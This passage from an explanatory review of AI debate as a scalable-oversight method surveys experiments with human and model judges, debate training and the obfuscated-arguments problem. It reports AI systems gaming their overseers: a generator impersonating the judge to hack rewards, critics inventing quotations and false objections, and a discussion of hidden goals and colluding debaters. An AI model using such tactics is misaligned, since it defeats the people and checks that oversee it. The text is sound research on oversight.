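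*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against the scientific literature. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were skeptical of those views. A judge rated a claim true or false, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then rated the claim again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant. The debaters and consultants had reference sources to cite, so there was still some information gap between them and the judges.

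| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points, but for skeptical judges its lead over consultancy was not statistically significant. Mainstream judges did badly with consultants because the consultants easily talked them out of correct answers. In 76 sessions, a mainstream judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end in only 39.5% of those sessions. So a lone adviser who could persuade people in either direction was a bigger danger than people clinging to their beliefs, and an opponent gave them a reason to resist the adviser.

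Carro and colleagues removed the reference sources in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. The false statements would seem plausible to someone with a broader misconception. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. About half the participants held the misconception at the start.

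The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is well within chance. The percentages suggest that about 92 people judged the basic debates and that 15 more of them were right afterwards than before. This improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements. If 92 people guessed, they would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

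Combining verdicts worked better. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

Carro and colleagues then gave the same debates to language models:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
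|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* correctly describes how accuracy changed but could mislead readers about who judged better. Claude Sonnet 4 was still right far more often after its apparent decline than people were after their improvement. The larger models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debates. Gemma was the real failure, since debate lowered its accuracy from fairly good to no better than guessing.

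Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. If so, the gains with human judges are more like those in the story experiments than they first appear. Nobody hid a document from these participants, but most knew little about the subject, and the debaters knew a lot.

To study beliefs in models, the researchers instructed some judges to hold the misconception. After a debate, the accuracy of these judges fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear what these changes measure, because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. The results may reflect which instruction each model prioritized.

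### Resolving the disagreement instead of winning it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues think competition between the debaters is the problem, because a weak judge may not be able to tell a good argument from a clever one. They instead have two models that disagree work together to find out which is right. On each turn, both models look for the crux, the specific premise or step that causes the disagreement, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge reads the discussion and gives a final answer.

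The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, got only 19.6% right without help. The table shows their average accuracy with help, next to the accuracy of the better of the two advisers.

| Advisers | Better adviser alone | Two separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
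| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Debate did very poorly here. One of the two advisers was right each time, so a judge could have scored 50% by guessing. Judges did better with two separate arguments than with a debate, which suggests that the exchange itself confused them.

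Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but on average it did slightly worse than trusting the better adviser. The judge also had almost no influence on the outcome. When the advisers agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it would almost never have rejected a wrong answer they shared. In tests with more capable judges and the GPT-4o and Claude pair, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

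Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason honestly, and they argue that a dishonest model would undermine debate just as much. But disagreement resolution, unlike debate, has no opponent who is rewarded for exposing lies. It may be a good way for two well-behaved models to pool their knowledge, but it does little to help a supervisor check whether the assumption of good behavior holds.

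### What changes when a model is the judge

The first argument for model judges is that they save human time. In Rahman and colleagues' study, human sessions took about 11 minutes each, and judging 121 claims in two formats took roughly 164 hours. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Kenton and colleagues could compare nine tasks, four judges and half a dozen formats only because no person had to read the transcripts.

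Model judges also allow better-controlled experiments. Researchers can replay the same debate to a stronger judge, remove the rebuttals or change one line of the instructions, which is harder to do with people because they learn, get tired and remember the last debate. Kenton and colleagues tested judges at four levels of ability and saw debate fail for both the weakest and the strongest. It would be very hard to recruit people at four known levels.

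The strongest argument for experiments with a model judge is that they test a part of the system developers would actually build, since a model would do most of the judging in real training. Irving and colleagues expected this in 2018 because a training run needs far more verdicts than people can give. Elasky and colleagues point out that developers usually collect human labels in advance, so by the time a model trains on them, the labels may describe answers it no longer gives. Before developers use a model judge, they suggest measuring whether the critic is more accurate than the judge on a small set of questions with known answers, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. In the forum discussion of the DeepMind paper, one participant thought that methods like debate might work for superintelligent systems if powerful AI eventually took over as judge.

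One objection to using model judges is that the proposal's claim, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", was about what a human judge would believe. Experiments with a model judge can test whether an opponent's objections help a weaker reasoner find errors, but not whether people can follow a debate between systems much more capable than they are, which Kenton and colleagues call a key uncertainty. A reward model trained on human judgments doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it learns people's mistakes too.

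Models also have weaknesses as judges. Kenton and colleagues' judges often favored an answer because of its position, especially in debates. The Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its ability would suggest, perhaps because models rate text from their own family higher. For reasons like these, debate might fail in an experiment with model judges and still work with people. The opposite might happen if the model already has knowledge of the subject that a person lacks.

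Two judges can be about equally accurate and still often disagree. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and people were right 70.1% of the time, but they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of the claims. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 58%. Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas with the ages, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges. Its accuracy in debates rose to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with the people it was imitating fell slightly, to 66.1%.

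## Training models by debate

The 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues was about how models would argue, and what they would answer, after long training to win debates. They hoped that models would be honest at the equilibrium this training approaches. Prompting two models to debate without training them shows how they argue now, but it can't test this hope because the models never adapt to the game.

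Suppose a prompted critic argues honestly in 999 debates out of 1,000 and wins 55% of them. In the remaining debate it invents a quotation, a trick that works 90% of the time. The critic's overall win rate is still about 55%, and someone who reads a hundred transcripts will probably never see the trick. But if the critic is then trained to win, training will reward the trick whenever it succeeds, so the critic will use it more often unless the opponent learns to expose it or the judge learns to ignore it.

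Prompting can also make debate look worse than it is, because models that haven't been trained to debate may have habits that training can fix. In a progress report, NYU's Alignment Research Group described untrained open-source models that opened with "Good morning, judge" and often ran out of space before reaching their main arguments.

Training also changes what researchers need to measure. If users see only the model's first answer, the judge matters only as a source of reward, so the main test is whether training improves the model's answers.

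### Learning to defend an assigned side

The early training experiments could not be used for that test because they assigned each debater a side, as the story debates had. A model that must defend the wrong answer half the time learns how to argue but not which answer to give.

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported the first such experiment in late 2023. Debaters based on Claude 2 argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed partly because models ignored what their opponents said, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Each debater's reward was the logarithm of the odds the judge gave its answer. If the judge gave answer A a probability of 80% and answer B 20%, the debater for A received log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, and the debater for B received −1.39.

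Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers. The debaters became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions and options stayed at about 67%. However, no judge became clearly more accurate when the debaters were stronger. The improvement therefore seems to have come from training the judge on correct answers, which would not be available for the tasks that debate is meant for. For those tasks, Radhakrishnan planned to train the judge on tasks with known answers, then freeze it and continue training the debaters on new tasks.

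The NYU group kept its judge fixed from the start. In its first results, from debates with one speech per side, judges became more accurate as debaters improved. But the same thing happened when the two speeches came from consultants who had no opponent, so the effect did not depend on debate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael extended the work to two rounds. Their debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate earlier debates by people and GPT-4, then improved it with a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Each version's score was the judge's final confidence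 in the debater's side, averaged over the continuations.

The standard method records only which version was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, and trained the model to prefer the first version with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 (r1 − r2)))

where r1 and r2 are the two scores. With scores of 0.8 and 0.6, P is about 80%. With scores of 0.8 and 0.79, it is about 52%, so the model learns little from a difference that may be noise.

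The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, initially agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though they were right only half the time. The researchers therefore trained it on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues, which made it more accurate and less overconfident.

Debate training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. Training consultants also made them more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

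After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultant seems to have quoted less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. When GPT-4o replaced the original judge, the debaters that had won most before still won most. This link was much weaker for consultants, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the original judge.

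The study also separated several things that a debate gives the judge:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, arguing for a randomly chosen side | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each side, judged together | 75% |
| Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Most of the nine-point difference came from hearing both sides and comparing them directly. Refutation, which the 2018 theory relies on, hardly mattered here. Replies added at most two points, and one-round debates were just as accurate. The judge was also a much more capable model than the debaters, whose only advantage was access to the story.

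### Critics that learn to condemn everything

In 2026, several teams stopped assigning sides to the debaters. Instead, one model solves a problem, another criticizes the solution, and a judge decides whether the solution is right. This lets researchers measure whether the solver improves at solving problems.

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B as both solver and critic on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. They also trained one solver without a critic and another using the correct answers to determine its reward. As they had hoped, the solver trained by debate had an accuracy between those of the other two. When Qwen3-30B also served as the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly without debate training.

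But the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, even correct ones. The weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first statement and then attack it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver kept improving under such a judge, which is possible because reinforcement learning depends mainly on how attempts at the same problem compare. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most right solutions get no reward, but they are still four times as likely to be rewarded as wrong ones. The solver can therefore learn from a badly biased judge, as long as the bias doesn't erase this difference. These results came from a single random seed, and the researchers had put more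 work into the debate prompts than into those for the solver alone.

### Selecting arguments instead of training

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried to approximate them by selecting among many responses. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. These came to more than 52,000 texts per problem and cost about $500. A weaker open model judged every combination, and the researchers calculated what would happen if each player chose the response most likely to win.

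In the ideal game, the solver picks the solution that scores highest after its strongest critique. Suppose the judge gives a wrong but polished solution 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. A solver rewarded on those scores alone will choose the wrong solution. If the strongest critique of each lowers the wrong solution's score to 0.3 and the correct one's to 0.7, the solver will choose the correct solution.

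The experiment used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval without a critic made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal helped further with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. Letting the solver use the same amount of extra text for its own reasoning worked less well than debate on programming and puzzles, but better on proofs.

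An ordinary prompted critic did about as well as one whose best critique was selected from ten attempts, so the experiment does not support the idea that both players have to improve together. Arcadia Alignment's explanation is that the solvers may not have faced enough pressure to defeat the simpler critic. The critics also wrote without hidden reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real mistake, which probably made the judge distrust them.

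During training, a model can discover a trick on one problem and apply it to all the others. Selection also leaves this out, because it picks responses separately for each problem from what the model can already write.

### A critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind led by Zachary Kenton published the strongest result so far for debate as a training method. Its paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, takes its last word from "reinforcement learning from AI feedback," which is training in which a model provides the judgments. The game works as follows:

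1. A generator reads a mathematics problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. A critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique.
3. A weaker judge reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is right. It does so eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favor. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

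If six of the eight votes favor the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both roles with different prompts, and about half of its training comes from each role. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays the same throughout training. To find out which statements help, the training program picks one turn at random, has the model write several versions of it, and continues the debate from each version.

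The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the weaker model supervised the stronger one for most of the run.

The team compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the answer key.

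| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key sets an approximate ceiling on what a perfect judge could achieve. Before rounding, it beat the judge alone by 4.67 points, and debate beat the judge alone by 2.11 points:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by replacing the answer key with a weak judge. This percentage is uncertain because the team trained with the answer key only once. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the figure would be 37% or 57%, respectively. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher than the judge-alone peak, but acknowledged that this probability is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem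 as independent.

### Why a stable peak matters

How accuracy changed after its peak matters more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, the generator's accuracy peaked early and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps.

A developer with an answer key could stop training at the right moment, so the 72.6% in the table is the simpler method's best result. On a task without an answer key, such as open-ended research, the developer would see only the rising reward and might mistake the decline for progress.

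To see whether the judge was losing its grip, the team measured how well its verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table gives a made-up example with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

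| | Early in training | After reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Generator's average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The generator is no better at mathematics in the second column, but its reward is a third higher. The judge still looks fairly accurate because most answers are right, but the MCC shows that it can now barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

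In the real runs without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator learned to add remarks in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and to declare some problems flawed. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonations by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

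The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer with a critic, and the generator did not learn to impersonate anyone. The generator still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that the problem itself was flawed. The judge kept checking solutions step by step, perhaps because the critic kept pointing to specific steps.

Slower learning could also have delayed reward hacking, which would explain part of the difference. To keep the two-player training stable, the team made the model learn at a quarter of the usual rate, and only half of that training was in solving problems. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how much of the delay came from slower learning.

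The team also tried to reduce reward hacking without a critic. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions, much as people did in the original human-feedback experiments, made the hacking faster. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the subsequent decline steeper. Early debates with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, so the team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. This conflicts with the result from Arcadia Alignment, where a fixed critic was enough. One possible reason is that a generator can learn to get past a fixed critic when training is long. But DeepMind's evidence comes from preliminary runs and Arcadia's from 28 problems, so neither result is conclusive.

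Another of DeepMind's experiments supports the concern about tricks that work on every problem. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded by the answer key did much worse on new problems than on those it had practiced, while a model rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward. Unlike mathematical skill, which often depends on the problem, a phrase that fools the judge can work on any of them.

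### The limit on the critic's words

DeepMind's result depended on keeping critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every game, because the judge tended to favor longer arguments. According to the team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the generator's accuracy collapsed. If every solution loses, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the generator has nothing to learn from.

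The team then limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward when it went over, but still let it reason privately at any length. All three limits worked about equally well, although with 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

With a limit, the critic often pointed to steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, but it still complained about supposed ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These complaints sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it almost never did. This happened both with a prompt that described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth and with one that asked for the strongest possible case against the solution. An experiment that used the honest prompt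 without any training would have given a very different impression of the game.

A limit of 150 words is enough to point out an arithmetic mistake, but it may not be enough to explain why a long proof fails or why a plausible research plan would give misleading results. Most people would also want more criticism than that before choosing between two transit plans. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that the limit may prevent the critic from describing subtle errors clearly.

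The DeepMind team sees its work as quite different from that of Wells and colleagues, whose critic made the judge steadily less reliable. It notes that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems in Wells and colleagues' easier test set, and that the judging was nearly perfect at the start. The team suspects that this is why they limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, so both the generator and the critic had more to learn.

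Wells and colleagues blamed the rules for the critic's false objections. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, had no incentive to be honest, and always spoke last. The false objections appeared with both judges, though more slowly with the stronger one, and the researchers expected the same result with other models and tasks.

DeepMind's early runs support this explanation. Its critic had the same incentive and also spoke last, and it exploited the judge even though the problems were hard and the models capable. The paper concludes that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless something restricts the players. The word limit therefore probably explains more of the difference than the choice of problems. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per statement, which is more than 500 words and at least three times DeepMind's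 highest limit.

Wells and colleagues suggested other rule changes, such as penalizing a critic when the solver can show that an objection is false, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. Such changes might protect the judge without limiting how much a critic can explain.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The DeepMind team next weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer work through most problems itself. Without a critic, the generator quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the generator reply to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, training against the weakened judge produced a generator almost as accurate as training against the normal judge without a reply.

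This is some of the best evidence that longer debates can help. In inference-only experiments by Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues, extra rounds generally made little difference. The DeepMind team also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with its normal judge, which was already doing well without one. Another round may help only when the judge can't work out the answer and training pushes the generator to exploit that. Comparing longer and shorter debates is also cleaner than comparing debate with no debate, because debates of both lengths involve two-player training.

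Against the weakened judge, however, the critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the generator had misread the problem. In its rebuttals, the generator used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The judge still focused more on mathematical details than it did without a rebuttal, and the generator's solutions improved. The rebuttal may have helped partly because the critic no longer spoke last, one of the changes that Wells and colleagues thought might be needed.

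### Models told to mislead

The team also tested whether debate training could correct a model that starts out misbehaving, by instructing the generator to give wrong answers. At first the generator made strange leaps of logic and ignored its own calculations. Its remarks sometimes revealed the instruction, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." After training, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as a generator with the normal prompt.

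Training did this even without a critic, because a model can usually convince a judge more easily by solving the problem than by defending nonsense. Reward hacking then began as before, and debate again curbed it.

In another run, the team told the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. This critic claimed to find arithmetic mistakes that weren't there, and it kept doing so despite training, because false objections to a correct solution also earn rewards. The judge became less reliable, but the generator's accuracy rose about as much as it did with a normal critic.

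The researchers call this a fairly mild test. The instruction was only a sentence or two in the prompt, and following it lowered the model's reward. A model with a hidden goal might behave well throughout training, leaving nothing for the reward to correct, and pursue the goal later. The team adds in a blog post that debate gives accurate rewards only if both players are trying to win. Two models that already shared a bad goal could agree to fool the judge.

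### How close this is to the 2018 game

DeepMind's game restores several parts of the original proposal. The generator chooses its own answer, and training never uses the answer key. The judge sees the same problem as both players, so its disadvantage is in ability, not information. Users get only the generator's first solution, as Irving and colleagues intended.

However, the two players no longer have equal roles. In the 2018 game, both could defend the same answer, so neither had to lie. Now the generator chooses its side, but the critic is in effect assigned the opposing one, because it can earn a reward only when the judge votes against the generator. When the generator is right, an honest critic earns nothing from a good judge, so the critic can earn more only by misleading the judge.

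The DeepMind team accepts that the critic may lie, provided the generator's first solution ends up correct. Its blog post compares the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This goal is weaker than the equilibrium described in 2018, where both players tell the truth. It is easier to reach, but the judge's task is harder, because the judge has to reward the right answer while one player is often dishonest.

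One worry from 2018, that training might go in circles, did not come true. The DeepMind team tested for cycles by playing generators from one stage of training against critics from slightly earlier or later stages. The critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the generator for about the first 40%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear cycles. The critic attacks throughout this game, so the generator always has attacks to defend against.

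Training can level off without the players reaching an equilibrium, let alone an honest one. Generator accuracy stopped short of the level reached with the answer key, and the researchers don't know why. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a newer version of debate with theoretical guarantees of honesty at equilibrium. The players instead settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence against the theory, but it shows that training can fail to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists.

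DeepMind also used no human judge. The 2018 plan was for a model judge to learn from human verdicts on debates, but DeepMind used a standard model. In the team's blog post, people design the rules, check the results and improve the game, partly because a single attempt at a future task might run to millions of tokens. They therefore need to notice when the game goes wrong. Without an answer key, a developer could still see that a critic was winning nearly every game, but it would be much harder to see that a judge was slowly accepting more wrong answers.

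Competition mathematics suits such experiments because each problem has one correct answer, but that also makes judging harder in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning behind it was wrong, so exposing a false step didn't settle the verdict. To be certain, the judge would have had to solve the problem itself, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

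## Arguments too large to check, and the revised theory of debate

A critic can read a whole solution to a competition problem, but debate was meant for questions whose full justification is far longer, such as whether a transit plan will work. In 2019, before language models could debate, OpenAI had people play all the roles and ran into trouble with long arguments. This led researchers to revise the theory.

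### People in place of models

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed that people play the part of the AI debaters until models were good enough. They thought debate could amplify a judge's good or bad reasoning. If judges drop a bias once someone points it out, debate could lead them to better verdicts than anyone reaches alone, but if they welcome whatever fits the bias, debaters would learn to supply it and the verdicts could get worse. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether most people were above it.

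In a fair test, the experimenters must know the right answer, the judge must not know it, and the full argument for it must be too long to fit into the debate. If the argument fit, the honest debater could simply write out a proof. The judge also shouldn't be able to spot a liar by signs that a machine wouldn't give. In the cat-and-dog game of 2018, for instance, a judge could have asked both players to spend 15 seconds naming details of the photograph, which is harder for a person inventing a picture than for one describing a real picture.

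Irving and Askell also tried a few debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge believed the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. For the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

### The physics debates

A team at OpenAI then spent the second half of 2019 on debates between people, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). The team took short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They chose such a high accuracy threshold because a small statistical edge would not show that honesty has a fundamental advantage.

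Free-form debates fell short, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from their weak points. The team responded by narrowing the debate each round. Each side supports its answer with a few claims, the other side objects to some of them, and the next round deals with only one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

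But debaters can easily make narrow claims ambiguous. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but its displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the opponent attacked.

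Barnes and colleagues therefore added cross-examination. A debater can ask about an earlier statement by questioning a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made it. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debater later attacked, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. Saving a copy is easy with a model, but with human debaters the team had to improvise, for example by asking a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

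The rules kept growing as dishonest debaters found new tactics:

| Problem | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions | Each round deals with one disputed claim |
| Shifting the meaning of a word | Cross-examination of a saved copy |
| Claims that are true but misleading together | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Returning to the same question forever | Choosing the next claim costs points |
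| Overstated certainty | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |

The last rule is less obvious than the others. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the liar says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever came closer to the outcome, the liar wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the honest answer scores better on average.

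### An error that nobody can find

None of these rules helped with a problem Beth Barnes ran into while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, ignoring friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

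Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), concluded that a dishonest debater can often deliberately give a long argument that contains an error, even if the debater doesn't know where the error is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't name a false step.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion follows only if every step is right. One step is wrong, neither debater knows which, and there is time to examine only five, so the chance of finding the error is 5%. Now suppose a judge starts out thinking an argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one such error. After seeing five good steps, the judge should put the chance that it is sound at 1 / (1 + 0.95), or about 51%, which is barely more than the 50% they started with. The honest debater can only say that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a dishonest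 debater could say the same about a correct argument.

A long argument isn't necessarily hard to check. If 20 of the 100 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, checking five at random would find an error in a false argument about 68% of the time.

Such arguments are also easy to produce. Suppose both debaters know from experience with similar projects that a tunnel will go over budget, and one has to argue that it won't. That debater picks a relevant claim that is about as likely to be true as false, say that the rock under the river is granite, and argues:

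1. The rock is granite.
2. If the rock is granite, the tunnel will stay within budget.

One of these claims has to be false. If the rock is granite, the second is false, and if not, the first is. Neither debater knows what the rock is, so neither knows which claim to attack. The dishonest debater can defend each claim with two more in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and the chance that any given claim is the false one is below 0.1%.

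Barnes and Christiano could construct arguments like this for all the physics questions they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look reliably different from these. The team wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments and already had around 30 claims in each. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

Their cleanest example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some value X and none above it. An opponent who could tell which claim is false would be well on the way to factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do. A judge might learn to distrust this argument, since factoring is famously hard and the test is proven to work. Barnes and Christiano expected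 sound and flawed everyday arguments to be harder to tell apart, because an expert's suspicion often rests on a feel for the subject that is difficult to justify to a layperson. But they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments, so it's unclear how often a determined opponent would fail.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. Its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a question split into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. Someone who sees only part of the tree of subquestions can't always tell such a split from a good one.

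### What the 2018 theorem assumed

The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computation, so an honest debater can always search the whole tree of arguments and find the false branch. In practice, the honest debater has to search for the flaw in an argument that the dishonest debater only had to write.

Irving and colleagues expected real debaters to have limited computing power, but hoped that models would have shortcuts for exploring huge arguments. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic, because the shortcuts that help a model answer a question may not help it find a mistake in someone else's argument. They concluded that a debate between realistic debaters can be trusted only when the debaters have enough computing power to verify the conclusion. In complexity theory, this reduces debate from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which someone writes out a complete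 proof of manageable length and a fast checker, which may use random numbers, verifies it. Debate loses much of its purpose if the debaters can write out the whole proof anyway.

### Writing everything out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accepted that limit and asked how little human effort it would take to check a complete argument. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and that the judge needs even less. The simplest version works like this:

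1. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check.
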